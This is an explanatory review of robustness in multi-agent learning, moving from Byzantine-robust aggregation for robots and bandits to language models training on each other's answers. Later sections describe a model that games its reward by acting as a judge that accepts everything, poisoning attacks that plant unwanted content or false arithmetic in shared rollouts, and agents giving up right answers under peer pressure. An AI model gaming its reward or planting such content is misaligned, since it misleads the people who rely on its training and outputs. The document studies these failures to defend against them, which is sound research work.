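The fifth robot can move the mean by any amount, but whatever it reports, the median stays at 1.0 and the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.03. If a second robot also reports 50 instead of 1.0, the median rises only to 1.1, but the trimmed mean jumps to 17.4 because it drops just one value from each end. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can move it without limit. This takes only one bad value for the mean, but about half the values for the median.

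Even a tiny share of faulty agents can ruin a plain average. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) simulated 2,000 Q-learning agents that sent updates to a central server. When the server averaged the updates, two faulty agents were enough to make the learned values useless.

### Combining whole networks

Agents that share network parameters send long lists of numbers. The receiver can take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately, but the result may be a combination that no agent sent. For example, if three agents send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), taking the medians gives (0, 0, 0). A neural network's behavior depends on how its parameters combine, so the resulting network can perform badly even if all three originals perform well.

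The medoid avoids this problem. It is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. In the corridor example, the total distance is 49.2 for 1.0, 49.3 for 1.1, 49.5 for 0.9 and 196 for 50, so the medoid is 1.0. A softer version, the soft-medoid, averages all the vectors and gives each a weight proportional to

e^(−D/τ)

where D is the vector's total distance to the others and τ is a constant called the temperature. A very low temperature gives the medoid and a very high one gives the plain average. In the example, τ = 1 gives 1.00 but τ = 100 gives 3.7, so the temperature has to suit the distances that actually occur.

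*Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods with eight agents that learned to control a simulated runner or balance a pendulum. Each agent practiced in its own copy of the environment and combined its actor and critic parameters with those of one or two neighbors. The attacker knew the networks, the combining rule and which agents were connected. It altered the parameters one agent sent to draw a chosen neighbor toward a bad policy.

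The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward with and without attacks, while the medoid's performance fell under attack. However, one attack was designed against averages and one against medians, and none against the medoid or soft-medoid. The network was also so sparse that four of the eight agents had only one neighbor. With two vectors, the soft-medoid is always a plain average, so any advantage over averaging must have started with the other four agents.

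Bhowmick and colleagues prove that both methods have a breakdown point of about half. The combined parameters therefore stay finite as long as most of an agent's neighborhood, counting the agent itself, is healthy, but they can still be wrong. A separate proof that learning converges assumes that there are no attacks and that the agents use linear functions instead of neural networks.

The paper also argues that combining parameters cannot increase the group's total error, but this is not always true. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 0, and two agents have 3 while the third has 0. The medoid is 3, so all three adopt it and the total error rises from 6 to 9. The paper's reasoning supports only the weaker claim that the largest error does not grow.

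### Recommendations that the receiver tests

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among K actions, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. If the agent learns alone with a good method, its regret grows roughly as K log T / Δ, where T is the number of steps and Δ is the gap in average reward between the best arm and the next best. It grows this way because the agent has to try each worse arm often enough to rule it out.

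Cooperating agents can divide this work. Each of n agents permanently explores about K/n arms and keeps two slots for recommended arms. Occasionally, it asks a random neighbor for its best arm and tries that arm. Once the best arm has reached every agent, each only has to keep checking its own share, and regret grows roughly as (K/n) log T / Δ.

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that a single malicious agent can cancel this gain by getting the honest agents to try one bad arm after another. They propose blocking senders whose recommendations do badly, for longer each time. A bad recommendation at step 10 blocks the sender until step 100, a second until step 10,000, and a third until step 100 million. This lets an honest agent return soon after an early mistake but eventually shuts out a persistent attacker.

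This proof assumes that every agent can contact every other. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022), by the same researchers, shows that blocking can fail badly in other networks. In its example, the honest agents form a line and one malicious agent is connected to all of them. The malicious agent's recommendations lead honest neighbors to block each other, and the time until the best arm reaches the end of the line grows doubly exponentially with the number of agents. Under the paper's improved rule, an agent blocks a sender only if the recommended arm did badly and the agent's own favorite has not changed recently. The second condition is included because an agent whose favorite is still changing has little basis for judging others.

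The theorem for the improved rule makes these assumptions:

- The honest agents form a connected network.
- Each arm's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and follow the same distribution for every agent.
- Exactly one arm is best, and at least one honest agent has it in its permanent share.

Malicious agents may recommend anything. The regret of an honest agent with d malicious neighbors is then at most of the order of

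(d + K/n) log T / Δ

plus a term that does not grow with T. In the long run, an agent suffers only from malicious agents that it is directly connected to.

With 100 arms, 25 honest agents and equally bad alternatives to the best arm, the theorem's constants give these limits on the part of regret that grows with time:

| Malicious neighbors | Limit compared with learning alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
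| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 30 or more | 100% |

However, the term that does not grow with T is large. If Δ is 0.1, one part of it, (K/Δ)², is a million before constant factors. With ten malicious neighbors, the saving in the table is only about 190,000 after a billion steps, so the theorem guarantees a gain only over extremely long runs.

Simulations showed gains much sooner. Vial and colleagues simulated 25 honest and 10 malicious agents with 100 arms and random connections. Agents using the improved rule had lower regret than agents that learned alone or cooperated without blocking, whether all, half or a quarter of the possible connections existed. The original blocking rule did worse than learning alone when only a quarter of the connections existed and the malicious agents used the cleverer of two attacks.

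*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) presents a later method that filters what neighbors send and works as long as fewer than half of each agent's neighbors are Byzantine. Its upper bound on regret improves with collaboration, whereas a 2023 result that tolerated up to a third did not show this improvement. A gap remains between the new bound and the best that any method could achieve.

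### Faulty agents in federated learning

In federated reinforcement learning, agents keep their experience private and send summaries of it to a central server. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) had each agent make B attempts at a task with the current policy and send the server a gradient, which lists how to change each parameter to earn more reward. They assume that fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine, meaning faulty or malicious, but an agent may be Byzantine in some rounds and honest in others.

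The server assumes that the gradient from an honest attempt is never more than a distance σ from the true one, so two honest gradients are at most 2σ apart. It filters them in three steps:

1. It finds the gradients that lie within 2σ of more than half of all the gradients.
2. It averages these and picks the one closest to the average as the center.
3. It keeps every gradient within 2σ of the center and averages those.

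This keeps all the honest gradients, and any faulty one that gets through is at most 3σ from the true gradient. The server first tries a smaller radius of

2σ √(V/B), with V = 2 log(2N/δ)

where N is the number of agents and δ is a small probability of error. With 10 agents, 100 attempts each and δ = 0.0002, the radius is about 0.96σ. If this keeps too few gradients, the server goes back to 2σ. The more attempts each agent makes, the closer together the honest gradients are and the less room a faulty one has.

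Fan and colleagues prove that, compared with an agent learning alone, the number of attempts each agent needs is of the order of

N^(−2/3) + α^(4/3)

where α is the share of faulty agents. Leaving out constants, ten honest agents each need 22% as many attempts as one agent alone. If three of the ten are faulty, this rises to 42%. With 1,000 agents and the same faulty share, it is 21%, and adding more agents hardly helps because the second term stays at 20%.

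The constants matter a great deal for small teams. In the full theorem, the term for ordinary noise has a factor of 8 and the term for faulty agents has a factor of 96V, so one faulty agent among ten makes the guarantee weaker than it is for an agent alone. The guarantee also covers only the size of the true gradient, which can be near zero at a mediocre policy, and it requires a trustworthy server and identical environments.

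The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. With three faulty agents among ten, two ordinary methods that averaged gradients did worse on the simulated runner than a single agent, and they learned nothing when the faulty agents acted at random. With the filter, the team did about as well as ten honest agents. Attackers that knew the filter and worked together reduced performance only slightly in the three tasks. The method in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) also removes the need for a trusted server by having the agents reach agreement among themselves.

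### The price of a faulty minority

The strongest recent results are for Q-learning with tables. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) describes a first version of its method in which each agent keeps its Q-values fixed for a whole round while it collects data. The agent then averages many samples of the Q-learning update's target value and sends the result to the server. This averaging brings the honest agents' reports close together before the server combines them. The server splits the agents into groups, averages the reports in each group and takes the median of those averages.

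With T samples per agent, the error is on the order of 1/√(NT) + √α/√T. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* uses a trimmed mean instead, which reduces the second term's factor of √α to α, apart from logarithmic factors. If 1% of agents are faulty, that factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The newer method also covers agents that see only one state at a time, and the number of communication rounds it needs grows only logarithmically with N and T.

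An agent learning alone has an error of the order of 1/√T, so the error with sharing, as a fraction of that, is roughly

1/√N + α

When 5% of agents are faulty, a group of 100 reduces the error to about 15% of a lone agent's, and a group of 10,000 reduces it to about 6%. No group, however large, can reduce it below 5% of a lone agent's error. The error still goes to zero as each agent collects more data, so faulty agents slow learning down without stopping it.

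Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order α/√T. They consider a single action with noisy rewards, whose average reward differs slightly between two environments. Faulty agents can choose their reports so that the server receives the same mixture of data in both. The server must then have an error of this size with probability at least 1/4 in one of the two environments, even if it receives every raw reward.

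The theorem's guarantee requires a large team, with at least 57 agents for 100 states, 50 actions, a million steps and a 5% chance of failure. Every honest agent must also keep trying every action in every state.

### When honest agents differ

These filters and robust averages rely on how far each report is from the others, so faulty reports are harder to spot when honest ones vary more. If four honest robots report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the median stays at 1.0 whatever a faulty fifth robot reports. The fifth robot can put the median anywhere between 1 and 2 if the honest reports are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

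More data brings the honest robots' reports together if they differ only because of noise. But if the robots have different motors or work in different wings, their reports stay apart, and an attacker can still hide false reports among them. Fan and colleagues' filter would then need a wider radius to keep every honest gradient, which would also let in worse faulty ones. Fan and colleagues, like Maity and Mitra, avoid this problem by assuming that all agents face the same environment.

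Differences between agents' environments cause errors even without an attacker. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) analyzes honest agents that use SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. When their environments differ, combining their updates biases the shared solution. A robust average does not remove this bias, because none of the reports are faulty.

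### Voting over subsets of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense that protects an agent's actions instead of its learning. The defense is certified, meaning that its guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit. Here, the attacker may change fewer than half of the messages an agent receives, but may change them in any way.

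During training, which involves no attacks, the agent learns to act on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages. Once deployed, it computes an action for every possible set of k messages. It then takes the action that most sets lead to or, for continuous actions such as speeds, the median.

Suppose a robot receives nine messages, two of them false, and k is 2. Of the 36 possible pairs of messages, 21 are clean, meaning they contain no false message. Because most pairs are clean, the median speed must lie between the lowest and highest speeds obtained from clean pairs. If the robot is choosing a route and the winning route gets more than 15 votes, at least one of those votes must come from a clean pair, since only 15 pairs contain a false message. The robot can check whether the winning route passes this threshold at every step if it knows the maximum number of false messages.

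When this condition holds throughout, the robot's reward is no lower than the worst it could get by acting on random clean pairs. That reward may still be poor, since two messages can omit something important. A larger k gives the robot more information but less protection. With k = 3, only 35 of the 84 possible sets are clean, so the guarantee for continuous actions no longer holds.

Sun and colleagues tested the defense with nine agents collecting food and ten managing inventories. With k = 2 and one or two false messages, defended agents earned about as much as they did without an attack. Undefended agents, and agents trained against attackers, sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate at all. With three false messages the guarantee no longer applied, but defended agents still did better than undefended agents and those trained against attackers.

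### The honest agent with a discovery

If four honest agents report a reward of 0 for an action and a fifth honest agent has found a reward of 10, the median, the trimmed mean and the medoid are all 0. The plain average is 2, which still partly reflects the discovery. But the five numbers form the same pattern as the corridor reports with the faulty 50, so no rule that uses only the numbers can keep the discovery and reject the fault.

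Voting has the same effect. With nine messages and k = 2, a discovery contained in only one message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, so the other 28 pairs can outvote those 8. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a defense based on random subsets of messages did badly even without attacks.

The four zeros may also mean only that four agents have never tried the action. In Maity and Mitra's basic method, an agent reports 0 for any action it did not try in a round. Their theorem assumes enough data for every agent to try every action, so the problem does not arise. In a second version, each agent can see only part of the environment, and the server combines reports about an action only from agents that can observe it, which excludes the zeros from the others.

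But this version needs every action in every state to be observed by as many agents as the first version needed in total, which is at least 57 in the earlier example. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a discovery made by only one agent, and no guarantee could if that agent might be faulty.

Vial and colleagues' agents test recommendations instead of voting on them. An agent that hears about an arm tries it, keeps it if its rewards are high and recommends it to others, so the best arm can spread from one honest agent to the whole network. But the agents test every false recommendation too. A delivery robot can safely try an unfamiliar corridor, but not a route where it might fall down the stairs. Testing also works only if the receiver would get the same reward as the sender.

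### False identities

A majority rule counts senders, so an attacker that can easily create senders can defeat it. If ten honest robots share a network with an attacker that uses eleven names, the attacker controls the median. Fan and colleagues' filter could likewise take one of the attacker's gradients as its center and discard the honest ones. Sun and colleagues justify their limit on false messages by noting that an attacker needs resources to take over each communication channel. This assumption is reasonable when every sender is a registered robot, but not when anyone can open a new account for free.

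Vial and colleagues (2020) note that their blocking method can work even when malicious agents far outnumber honest ones, because the gain from sharing depends on the number of malicious agents relative to the number of arms. However, each new name starts out unblocked and gets its own chances to recommend bad arms. In the example with 100 arms, an honest agent with 30 false neighbors loses the whole long-run gain from sharing. Adding more names cannot raise the limit on its long-run regret above the limit for learning alone, but it can delay the spread of the best arm. The proof also assumes a fixed set of agents, so it does not cover an attacker that keeps returning under new names.

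## Do language models learn better when they train on each other's answers?

Language models can also learn by trial and error. A model writes a complete answer to a question, called a rollout, and a program called a verifier checks whether the result is correct. Writing and checking answers often takes up most of the computation in this training, so researchers have tried letting models learn from each other's answers. This has helped in several experiments, but when different models simply pooled their answers, they performed worse than models that trained alone.

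### One score for a whole answer

The experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or close relatives of it. The model answers the same question several times, and the verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

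Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

If the four answers are all wrong or all right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The advantage applies to every word of an answer, so training reinforces a needless remark in a right answer as well as the step that solved the problem.

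### Eight models that share questions

*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). In each round, every model writes eight answers to each of its own questions and sends the questions and answers to the other models as plain text. It then picks some of what it receives, scores the answers itself, and trains on them as if it had written them, even when it would have been unlikely to do so.

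The main test trained eight copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, for 2,000 rounds on arithmetic, logic and other puzzles. Each model trained on eight questions per round, and the researchers varied how many came from other models.

| Own questions | Questions from others | Total reward | Compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | 1.52 |
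| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | 1.68 |

Taking half the questions from other models nearly doubled the total reward, although each model wrote only half as many answers. With six questions from others, the total was lower and the models' scores fluctuated strongly. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse models' answers, and that the pool got worse because the models took a lot from it and added little.

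However, the comparison has a confound. The sharing models discarded other models' questions whose advantages were all 0, then chose from the rest. The models that didn't share had to use all of their own questions, including those they could learn nothing from.

A rough calculation suggests that discarding useless questions could explain most of the benefit of sharing. Spread over eight models and 2,000 rounds, the totals come to between 0.035 and 0.068 per model per round. If these are average scores per answer, the models were right about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model has a 34% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right, so without sharing it would have about 2.7 useful questions per round. With two questions from others it would have 4.0, and with four it would have 5.3. These are 1.5 and 2 times as many, very close to the measured gains, though the match is partly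 luck because real questions vary in difficulty.

It might also explain the drop at six. The other seven models would then supply only 14 questions per round, and about five of those would be useful, so a model couldn't fill six places without repeats. All eight models would also train on nearly the same questions.

A fairer baseline would be a lone model that wrote extra answers and discarded the useless questions. It would have to write about three times as many answers to fill all eight places. Sharing would still save work, but the saving would come from having more questions to choose from. Amico and colleagues instead interpret the result as one model's insight spreading to the others.

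A public demonstration provides some evidence that discarding answers doesn't fully explain the benefit of sharing. Thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers, and the models picked shared answers at random, without discarding any. The same 0.5-billion-parameter model did significantly better in the group than alone after about 175 rounds. A stronger model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, did about equally well either way. Amico and colleagues work for Gensyn, the company that runs the demonstration's platform, so they have an interest in the result.

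### Pooling answers from different models

In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained pairs of different models on 7,500 mathematics problems. In the simplest version, both models answered every question and each trained on all the answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model (partner) | Untrained | Alone | Alone, twice the answers | Simple pooling | Corrected pooling |
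|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (4B-Instruct) | 63.5 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4B) | 78.9 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (4B-Base) | 33.8 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (1.7B-Base) | 41.2 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Llama3.2-3B) | 41.2 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 28.9 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

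Simple pooling did worse than training alone in every row. The first two models ended up worse than they were before training, although a verifier had scored every answer they learned from.

One likely cause is that training compares both models' answers with a common average. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 40%, so the common average is 60%. B's own answers then have a negative advantage on average, so training discourages B's usual way of writing, including its sound steps. Training also reinforces A's habits, whether or not they helped, because A's answers have a positive advantage on average.

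Zhang and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the partner's rewards by the ratio of the two models' success rates. When computing its average, B halves A's rewards and gets 40%, while A doubles B's rewards and gets 80%. The method then compares each model's answers with that model's usual performance. It also makes B learn twice as strongly from A's answers and A half as strongly from B's. Finally, it limits the effect of answers the learner would have been unlikely to write.

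With these corrections, the models scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher than models that trained alone on twice as many of their own answers. Qwen3-4B did better than that baseline when it trained alone with ordinary GRPO, reaching 71.7%. Compared with each model's best result alone, the average gain is 2.7 points. Five repeats with one pair gave consistent gains on one of the tests. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rescaled average, the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell back to 46.5%, about the same as training alone, so the gain depended on the correction and not just on having more answers.

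The stronger model in each pair also improved. In the pair of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller model had a higher success rate on 8.4% of the problems. The method underrates a weaker model on such problems because it uses one success rate per batch.

SAPO needed no such correction, possibly because all its models started as copies of one model. It also keeps the eight answers to a question together, so it compares a sender's answers only with each other.

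### How much noise another model's answers add

Even with the right average, a learner has to allow for the fact that its partner writes different answers. It can use an importance weight, as in SEAC, and divide its own probability of writing an answer by the sender's. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026), a theorem shows that this removes the bias if the sender could have written everything the learner might write. But the limit on the update's variance, or noise, is multiplied by

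1 + χ² = Σ π(y)² / μ(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, π(y) is the learner's probability of writing y and μ(y) is the sender's. The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, is 0 when the two models behave identically.

Suppose a problem can be solved by algebra or by drawing a diagram, and the learner uses each method half the time.

| How often the sender draws a diagram | Weight of each diagram answer | 1 + χ² |
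|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 |
| Never | Undefined | Infinite |

If the sender draws a diagram 10% of the time and the learner 50%, the learner needs up to about 2.8 times as many answers for an equally precise update, because a few diagram answers have to represent half of its own behavior. If the percentages are reversed, the factor is only 1.6. A sender that tries many methods is therefore easier to learn from than one that nearly always uses the same method.

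Written answers make the problem worse because the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If each of 500 tokens had a weight of only 1.01, the answer's weight would be about 145.

Researchers therefore limit the weights, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. This reduces noise but brings back some bias. If diagram answers make up 10% of the sender's answers, they would count for about 14% of the total weight when they should count for half. Liu and colleagues averaged the weights over the length of each answer and found that 11% of answers fell outside these limits when two Qwen models shared answers, and 70% when a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did.

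Leaving out the weights can make a learner less accurate. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which a learner is right a third of the time, makes one mistake about 63% of the time and makes another 4% of the time. The sender makes the second mistake 92% of the time, so training on its answers mostly discourages that mistake. This raises the probability of the learner's other answers in proportion to how likely they already are, so its usual mistake gains the most. The right answer works out to be slightly less likely after training, even though the verifier scored every answer correctly.

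### Sharing answers, scores or rescues

Liu and colleagues compared three forms of what they call mutual reinforcement learning, in which models learn at the same time and keep separate parameters. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, a layer between them converts one model's answers and probabilities into a form the other can use.

- Peer Rollout Pooling gives the learner all of its peers' answers, with importance weights.
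- Cross-Policy GRPO Advantage Sharing gives it only their rewards. The learner still trains on its own answers but compares them partly with how well the whole group did.
- Success-Gated Transfer gives it a peer's answer only if all of its own answers to the question were wrong and a peer found a right one. Training then makes that answer more likely, with a tenth of the weight of the ordinary GRPO update.

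Sharing rewards can change how much credit a learner's answers get, but it cannot show the learner a solution it has never found. Success-Gated Transfer does show the learner such solutions, and it does so less often as the learner improves. If the learner is right 10% of the time and its peer 50%, and each gives five answers, the transfer happens on 57% of attempts at a question. Once the learner is also right 50% of the time, this falls to 3%.

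The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized for mathematics, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general-purpose model. The extra processing was measured on a sample of 3.2 million tokens of answers from two pairs of models.

| Form | Extra tokens to process | Mathematics result compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | 3,238,926 | Lower on average, worse for the weaker model |
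| Shared rewards | 0 | Slightly higher by the end |
| Success-Gated Transfer | 21,168 | 1.0 and 3.8 points higher |

Pooling without proper importance weights did worse still. The mathematics model ended at 58% instead of 69%, and the other model peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%. Zhang and colleagues' corrected pooling did better than training alone. The results may differ because Peer Rollout Pooling still compares all the answers with one unadjusted average.

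Timing also seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues first trained each model alone and then had it imitate the other's right answers, the two models' accuracy was 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than with training alone. The later imitation covered questions the learner could already solve, and the learner no longer practiced on its own answers, much like the passive agents that had only another agent's records.

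Success-Gated Transfer also did well with other models, including a Llama and a Ministral model that scored 10 to 30 points higher than when trained alone on several tests of science and everyday reasoning. Some of these gains may come from learning the required answer format. The verifier rejected correct answers in the wrong format, and several models started with low scores. A model that never uses the required format gets five zeros and learns nothing from GRPO, but it can see the format in a single answer from a peer. Similarly, Amico and colleagues dropped a reward for correct formatting because the format spread through the group almost immediately.

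Liu and colleagues checked that the transferred answers suited the question by measuring how surprising each one was to the learner. They compared this with how surprising the learner found a correct answer by the same peer to a different question. The matching answer was less surprising to all four learners, for example 0.32 against 0.42 per token for the mathematics model. This is weak evidence, since even a wrong answer to the same question would probably be less surprising than an answer to a different one. The comparison also involved no training. A better control would be to train one learner on mismatched answers and see whether it still improved.

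Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so a gain of 1 point could easily be due to chance, though a gain of 3.8 points is less likely to be. The models in all these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

### What a right answer can hide

In all these methods, the verifier filters the answers. It is a better filter than most of those used for robots because it checks the answer itself rather than relying on the sender's reputation or the majority's opinion. But it usually checks only the final result.

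*FAPO* (2025) reports that 20% to 40% of right answers from various language models contained flawed reasoning. In a simulation of training, accuracy rose steadily while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. These answers helped at first, because they led models to results that the models could not yet reach with sound reasoning. Later they held models back, because training on them rewarded unreliable methods. A model learning from others' answers might therefore benefit from accepting such answers early in training and rejecting them later.

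*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) adds that the reasoning behind right answers was worse on questions the model had found hard at the start, and on some of these it stayed poor throughout training. This is a concern for Success-Gated Transfer, which copies answers only on questions where the learner has failed every time. A verified answer may also be a lucky guess, since a peer that picks at random five times on a question with four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once. In one group of three models, the transfer was triggered on 31% of questions in HellaSwag, where each question has four options, but on only 9% of mathematics questions.

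Verifiers make mistakes too, especially when they are language models, which often accept wrong answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines systematic mistakes, which a verifier repeats in the same kind of case. Depending on the mistake, training slowed down, stopped improving the model too early, or collapsed. Occasionally rejecting a right answer at random mostly wastes effort, but if a verifier always accepts a certain wrong argument, the model learns to use it.

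Verification also depends on a correct answer key. In SAPO, the sender supplies the question, its answers, the key and the instructions for checking. If the sender's key gives 17 × 6 as 112 instead of 102, a receiver will reward 112 even if it scores the answers itself. For an independent check, receivers need to hold their own keys or recompute the sender's, which is easy for multiplication but may be as hard as solving the problem in other cases.

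Wrong keys can limit what a model learns without causing an obvious failure. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* cites a 2026 experiment by Zhu and Kang in which random keys made training collapse completely, but using another language model's wrong answers as keys only reduced the gains. A careless sender whose keys are plausible but wrong could therefore hold other models back for a long time before anyone noticed.

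### Answers corrupted on purpose

An attacker has few ways to interfere when a model trains on its own answers using GRPO and a fixed verifier. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this training uses no outside preference labels, which attackers can corrupt in other methods. If the model also accepts answers from unknown sources, attackers can interfere through those answers.

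In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested groups of four small models that shared answers for training. One model in each group was malicious. Its answers reached the right result and earned the full reward, but also contained unwanted content. GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so the honest models learned the unwanted content along with the solution. The results are averages of five runs.

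| What the attacker corrupted | Effect on honest models without a defense | Likelihood check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text in the reasoning | In nearly all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| One arithmetic fact | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Spread until about round 50, then disappeared |
| Use of outside program code | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
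| Length of answers | More than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The likelihood check works when all the models are identical. The receiver tests whether every token in an answer is among its own 50 most likely tokens at that point. Irrelevant text fails, but a wrong number after an equals sign can pass. Long answers pass because the attacker took them from the model itself. If the models also share their random settings and their computers give exactly reproducible results, a receiver could recreate an answer and detect any change. Neither method works between different models, where an unlikely answer may just reflect how another model writes.

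The judge is a separate language model that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds something wrong. Blagoev and colleagues also measured what share of answers different judges accepted.

| Judge | False arithmetic | Irrelevant text | Good honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 14 billion | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 14 billion, no reasoning before the verdict | 19% | 86% | 95% |
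| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge was the best at catching irrelevant text, but it also rejected a quarter of the good answers. If a quarter of incoming answers contain irrelevant text, about 1.6% of the answers this judge accepts will contain it, compared with about 11% for the largest judge. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the mathematics and ignore additions that don't affect it.

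None of the attackers tried to get past a defense. A real attacker could write answers designed to fool the judge, much as Xue and colleagues' attacker learned to get past a fixed filter. Blagoev and colleagues also had the models in training act as their own judges, which worked poorly because a model earns more reward by accepting everything. They advise against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because early in training the group needs the rare right answers. Success-Gated Transfer would be vulnerable to the same attacks because it makes a peer's whole answer more likely, including anything the verifier doesn't check.

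### Traits that no one can see in the text

Reading an answer carefully may not be enough either, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when they are unrelated to that trait. This is called subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told one model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated texts. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. Earlier work found the same effect with worked mathematics solutions, the kind of text models share in the experiments above.

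Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The student in the original experiments also only imitated its teacher, whereas in GRPO it learns from rewards, usually using its own answers. Success-Gated Transfer is closer to imitation, but it copies few answers.

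The risk might build up if models pass answers along a chain. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies such chains by examining both the models' behavior and their internal workings. It warns that a model may still carry a trait that its behavior no longer shows. A receiver that checks only how its own model behaves after each exchange could miss such a trait.

### Tasks without a checker

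For many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, no program can decide whether an answer is right. Researchers are trying to train models without answer keys even on some questions that have definite answers. For example, *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) trains different search agents together.

One substitute is to treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose a group gives eight answers to a question, and five make the same mistake while three are right. The five wrong answers each get an advantage of 0.77, and the three right answers each get −1.29. Training then makes the mistake more common in the next round, which increases its majority. Adding models may not help much, because models that have trained on each other's answers are likely to share more mistakes.

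## Do language-model agents judge well what other agents tell them?

An agent built on a language model can change its behavior without any training, because the model's output depends on its context. The context can contain instructions, messages from other agents and notes from earlier tasks.

Suppose language models control the delivery robots. If A tells B that the east corridor is blocked, B may take the detour, but the message has no further effect once B starts a new task with an empty context. If A instead writes "avoid the east corridor" in a file that every robot reads before setting off, they may all take the detour for months. A stored note therefore persists much as a learned policy does, though it is easier to undo than a change to a network's parameters because someone can find and delete it. Deleting it does not remove any notes that other robots based on it.

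### Giving up right answers

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested how easily other agents can get a language model to abandon a right answer. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. Each of 11 models answered alone, then again after seeing six scripted agents all give the same answer. In two versions, the model also saw how these agents had answered five earlier questions, but not which answers were right.

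The table shows how often the largest model in each of five series dropped an answer it had got right alone.

| Model | Agents wrong, no history | Agents right before, wrong now | Agents wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
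| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

In the last column, the models abandoned correct answers even though all six agents agreed with those answers. Weng and colleagues conclude that models come to doubt other agents more readily than to trust them.

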